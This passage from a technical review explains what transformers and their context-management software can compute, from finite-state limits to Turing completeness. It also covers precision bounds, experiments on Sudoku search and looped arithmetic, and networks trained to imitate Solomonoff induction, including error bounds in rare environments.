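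Cui and colleagues object that proofs like this aren't about a single model. A deployed model has a fixed window, so a proof that provides a larger window for longer inputs is about a family of models. They ask instead what a fixed model can do together with the software that manages its text when the window is full. The answer depends heavily on the software:

| What the software does | What the whole system can compute |
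|---|---|
| Replaces older text with a summary | At most what a finite-state machine can |
| Drops a token from the front of a queue and adds a new one at the back | What a Turing machine can with memory proportional to the input's length |
| Does the same, but may add two tokens at a time | Whatever a Turing machine can |
| Lets the model read and write an external memory | Whatever a Turing machine can |

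The last two lines come from earlier work by Dale Schuurmans and others.

A system that relies on summaries can't always tell whether two long strings are identical. Suppose its window holds a million tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, or about 17 million bits. There are far more strings of 20 million bits than possible window contents, so at least two different strings must leave the system in the same state. If it then reads one of these two strings, it will give the same answer whichever of them came first, and in one case that answer will be wrong.

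The queue can do more because it keeps the whole text outside the window. Each step removes one token and adds one, so the text never gets longer than the input, but it could grow without limit if each step added two. Turing completeness also requires unlimited external memory, so calling these systems Turing complete involves the same idealization as calling a laptop Turing complete. Cui and colleagues add that software able to run Python programs would make the system Turing complete whatever the transformer did.

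#### Limits that remain with an unlimited window

Qiao and colleagues study a fixed transformer that can read and write text of any length. If it rounds its numbers to a fixed number of digits, the signals that mark each token's position eventually repeat, and the attention to any single token can fall so low that it rounds to zero. Beyond some length, the transformer can no longer tell apart all the sums 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on. Each sum has a different answer, so the transformer can't answer every one correctly, even if it writes out its steps.

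Unlimited precision doesn't fully solve the problem. Qiao and colleagues prove that changing any one token except the last in a text of n tokens changes the transformer's output scores by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, where L is the number of layers. With three layers and a million tokens, this is about 0.0002 times the constant. Changing one digit can change the answer to a long sum but barely changes the scores, so the transformer can't always score the right token above the others by a fixed margin. Qiao and colleagues leave open whether a transformer with unlimited precision could be Turing complete if any margin, however small, were enough.

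They also show that running transformers in a loop removes the limit. One transformer determines whether to continue, another carries out the next step of a Turing machine, and simple software writes the result to an external memory. Each transformer handles only a short task, so low precision is enough.

Brösamle and Eckstein keep the precision low and let the transformer's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. For each step of a Turing machine, their transformer writes one token that records the new state, the symbol written and the head's movement. At regular intervals it also writes out the head's position in binary. To read the current square, the transformer finds the last token that recorded a write there, using a binary search that takes about one layer for each binary digit of a position in the text. A million steps therefore require only about twice as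 many layers as a thousand.

If the transformer regularly replaces its text with a summary of the machine's tape, the transformer's size needs to grow only with the logarithm of the memory the machine uses. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that a common 16-bit number format is precise enough for texts of up to about 10^38 tokens. So low precision alone doesn't prevent such a simulation for texts that anyone could produce.

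### What trained models do

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Brösamle and Eckstein point out that transformers are hard to train to imitate finite-state machines, even though their construction shows that such weights exist.

They tested the difference by training small transformers to imitate a program that solves Sudoku by trial and error. Some models wrote out the whole search, while others replaced their text with a summary at regular intervals. Six layers were enough for the models that used summaries. Models of the same size that kept the whole text did badly on long searches, even when their training included searches of up to 16,384 tokens. Increasing the number of layers to eight fixed this, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. Their theory suggests adding layers, whereas earlier proofs suggested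 increasing the precision.

A larger model, which used summaries, was trained only on puzzles that the search program solves in at most 4,096 tokens. It solved 99.96% of 10,000 test puzzles, and 92 of the 100 hardest, which each needed one million to nine million tokens. The search takes longer on hard puzzles but needs no more memory, so the model could keep applying the same steps. However, the model learned from complete records of a known algorithm, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would learn the algorithm without such records.

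Qiao and colleagues tested three language models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. They had each model answer in a single response, which could include written steps, and also work in a loop. In the loop, the model selected the next operation and calculated its result, and ordinary software put the result back into the expression. With 30 operators, the loop raised accuracy by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air.

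Across all expressions, GLM4.5-air got 72.92% right in a single response and 83.38% in the loop. Its mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, but formatting errors, including answers cut off at the length limit, rose from 11 to 90. On short expressions, the loop sometimes did no better than a single response, or did worse, because it gave the model more chances to make a mistake. All these expressions fit easily into a context window, so the experiment measures reliability and doesn't test the theorem about unlimited length. The models are also much weaker than the strongest now available.

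### Networks trained to imitate Solomonoff induction

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained networks on the output of random programs for a universal Turing machine (*Learning Universal Predictors*, 2024). If shorter programs come up more often, in the proportions Solomonoff's theory requires, Solomonoff's mixture is the predictor with the lowest average log loss. A network that reached this minimum would make the same predictions as the mixture without searching through programs each time.

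Some programs run forever, so generating training data from programs requires limits. Grau-Moya and colleagues consider only programs up to a fixed length, stop each one after a fixed number of steps, and cut off its output at a fixed number of symbols. This gives a computable mixture, which approaches Solomonoff's as the three limits grow. A perfectly trained network would therefore imitate a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument would apply to it. The training data would also contain no examples of a program that recovers halting answers from a count if that program needed more steps than the limit.

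Random programs often produce nothing of interest. Grau-Moya and colleagues found that choosing some instructions more often than others produced 137 times as many interesting programs. They also proved that, under mild conditions, the mixture remains universal after this change.

Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on sources for which the best possible predictor is known. The probability of each symbol in these sources depends on a varying number of recent symbols, up to 24. On 6,000 new sequences of 256 symbols, the largest transformer and the largest LSTM (an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory) matched the best predictor. Larger networks did better in every architecture. These sources need only a limited memory of the past, so success on them is weak evidence about programs in general. They also report that large transformers trained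 on program output could apply what they had learned to other tasks.

Training never reaches the minimum loss exactly. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) calculates how this affects prediction error. If a network's expected total loss is within 0.01 bits of the minimum, its extra prediction error is small on average over environments, in the proportions used for training. In a rare environment, the extra error can be very large.

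For example, suppose an environment always produces the same sequence and has a weight of 2^(−20) in the mixture, or about one in a million. Suppose also that, after some point, the mixture gives the sequence so far a probability of about 2^(−20). A network could give even odds on the next 10,485 symbols of this sequence and match the mixture everywhere else. This adds at most one bit of loss per symbol, in only about one sequence in a million, so it raises the expected loss by less than 0.01 bits. In the rare environment, though, the network guesses 10,485 times, while the exact mixture makes at most 20 mistakes in total.

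Li and Teng prove that damage on this scale is possible for infinitely many computable environments, and that each additional bit of complexity can double it. They don't show that ordinary training produces such networks, but their result explains why a good average score guarantees little about very unusual environments, such as a world where halting boxes are sold. Extra training data can help. If it raised the environment's weight to 2^(−10), the same 0.01 bits would allow only about ten spoiled predictions.

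### Writing about an uncomputable world

King observed that GPT-4 can write "suppose the world is non-computable". This is weak evidence that it can reason about such a world, because people have written similar sentences and a model trained to predict text learns to produce them. A better test would be whether a model can draw conclusions from the supposition, such as deriving one of a halting box's answers from another. Writing out the steps helps a model do this, and a proof checker could verify each step.

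A model that passed this test would show that it can manipulate a description of the oracle, as a proof search manipulates axioms, but it would not have computed the oracle's answers. If the rule for choosing each token is fixed and computable, an ordinary program could produce all the model's replies about programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, however much memory the model has, so some replies must be wrong or missing. The model can correctly say that a program that counts to 10^100 halts, because this has a short proof. For Antihydra, which no one has proved to halt or to run forever, it can give only a probability, as a person would.
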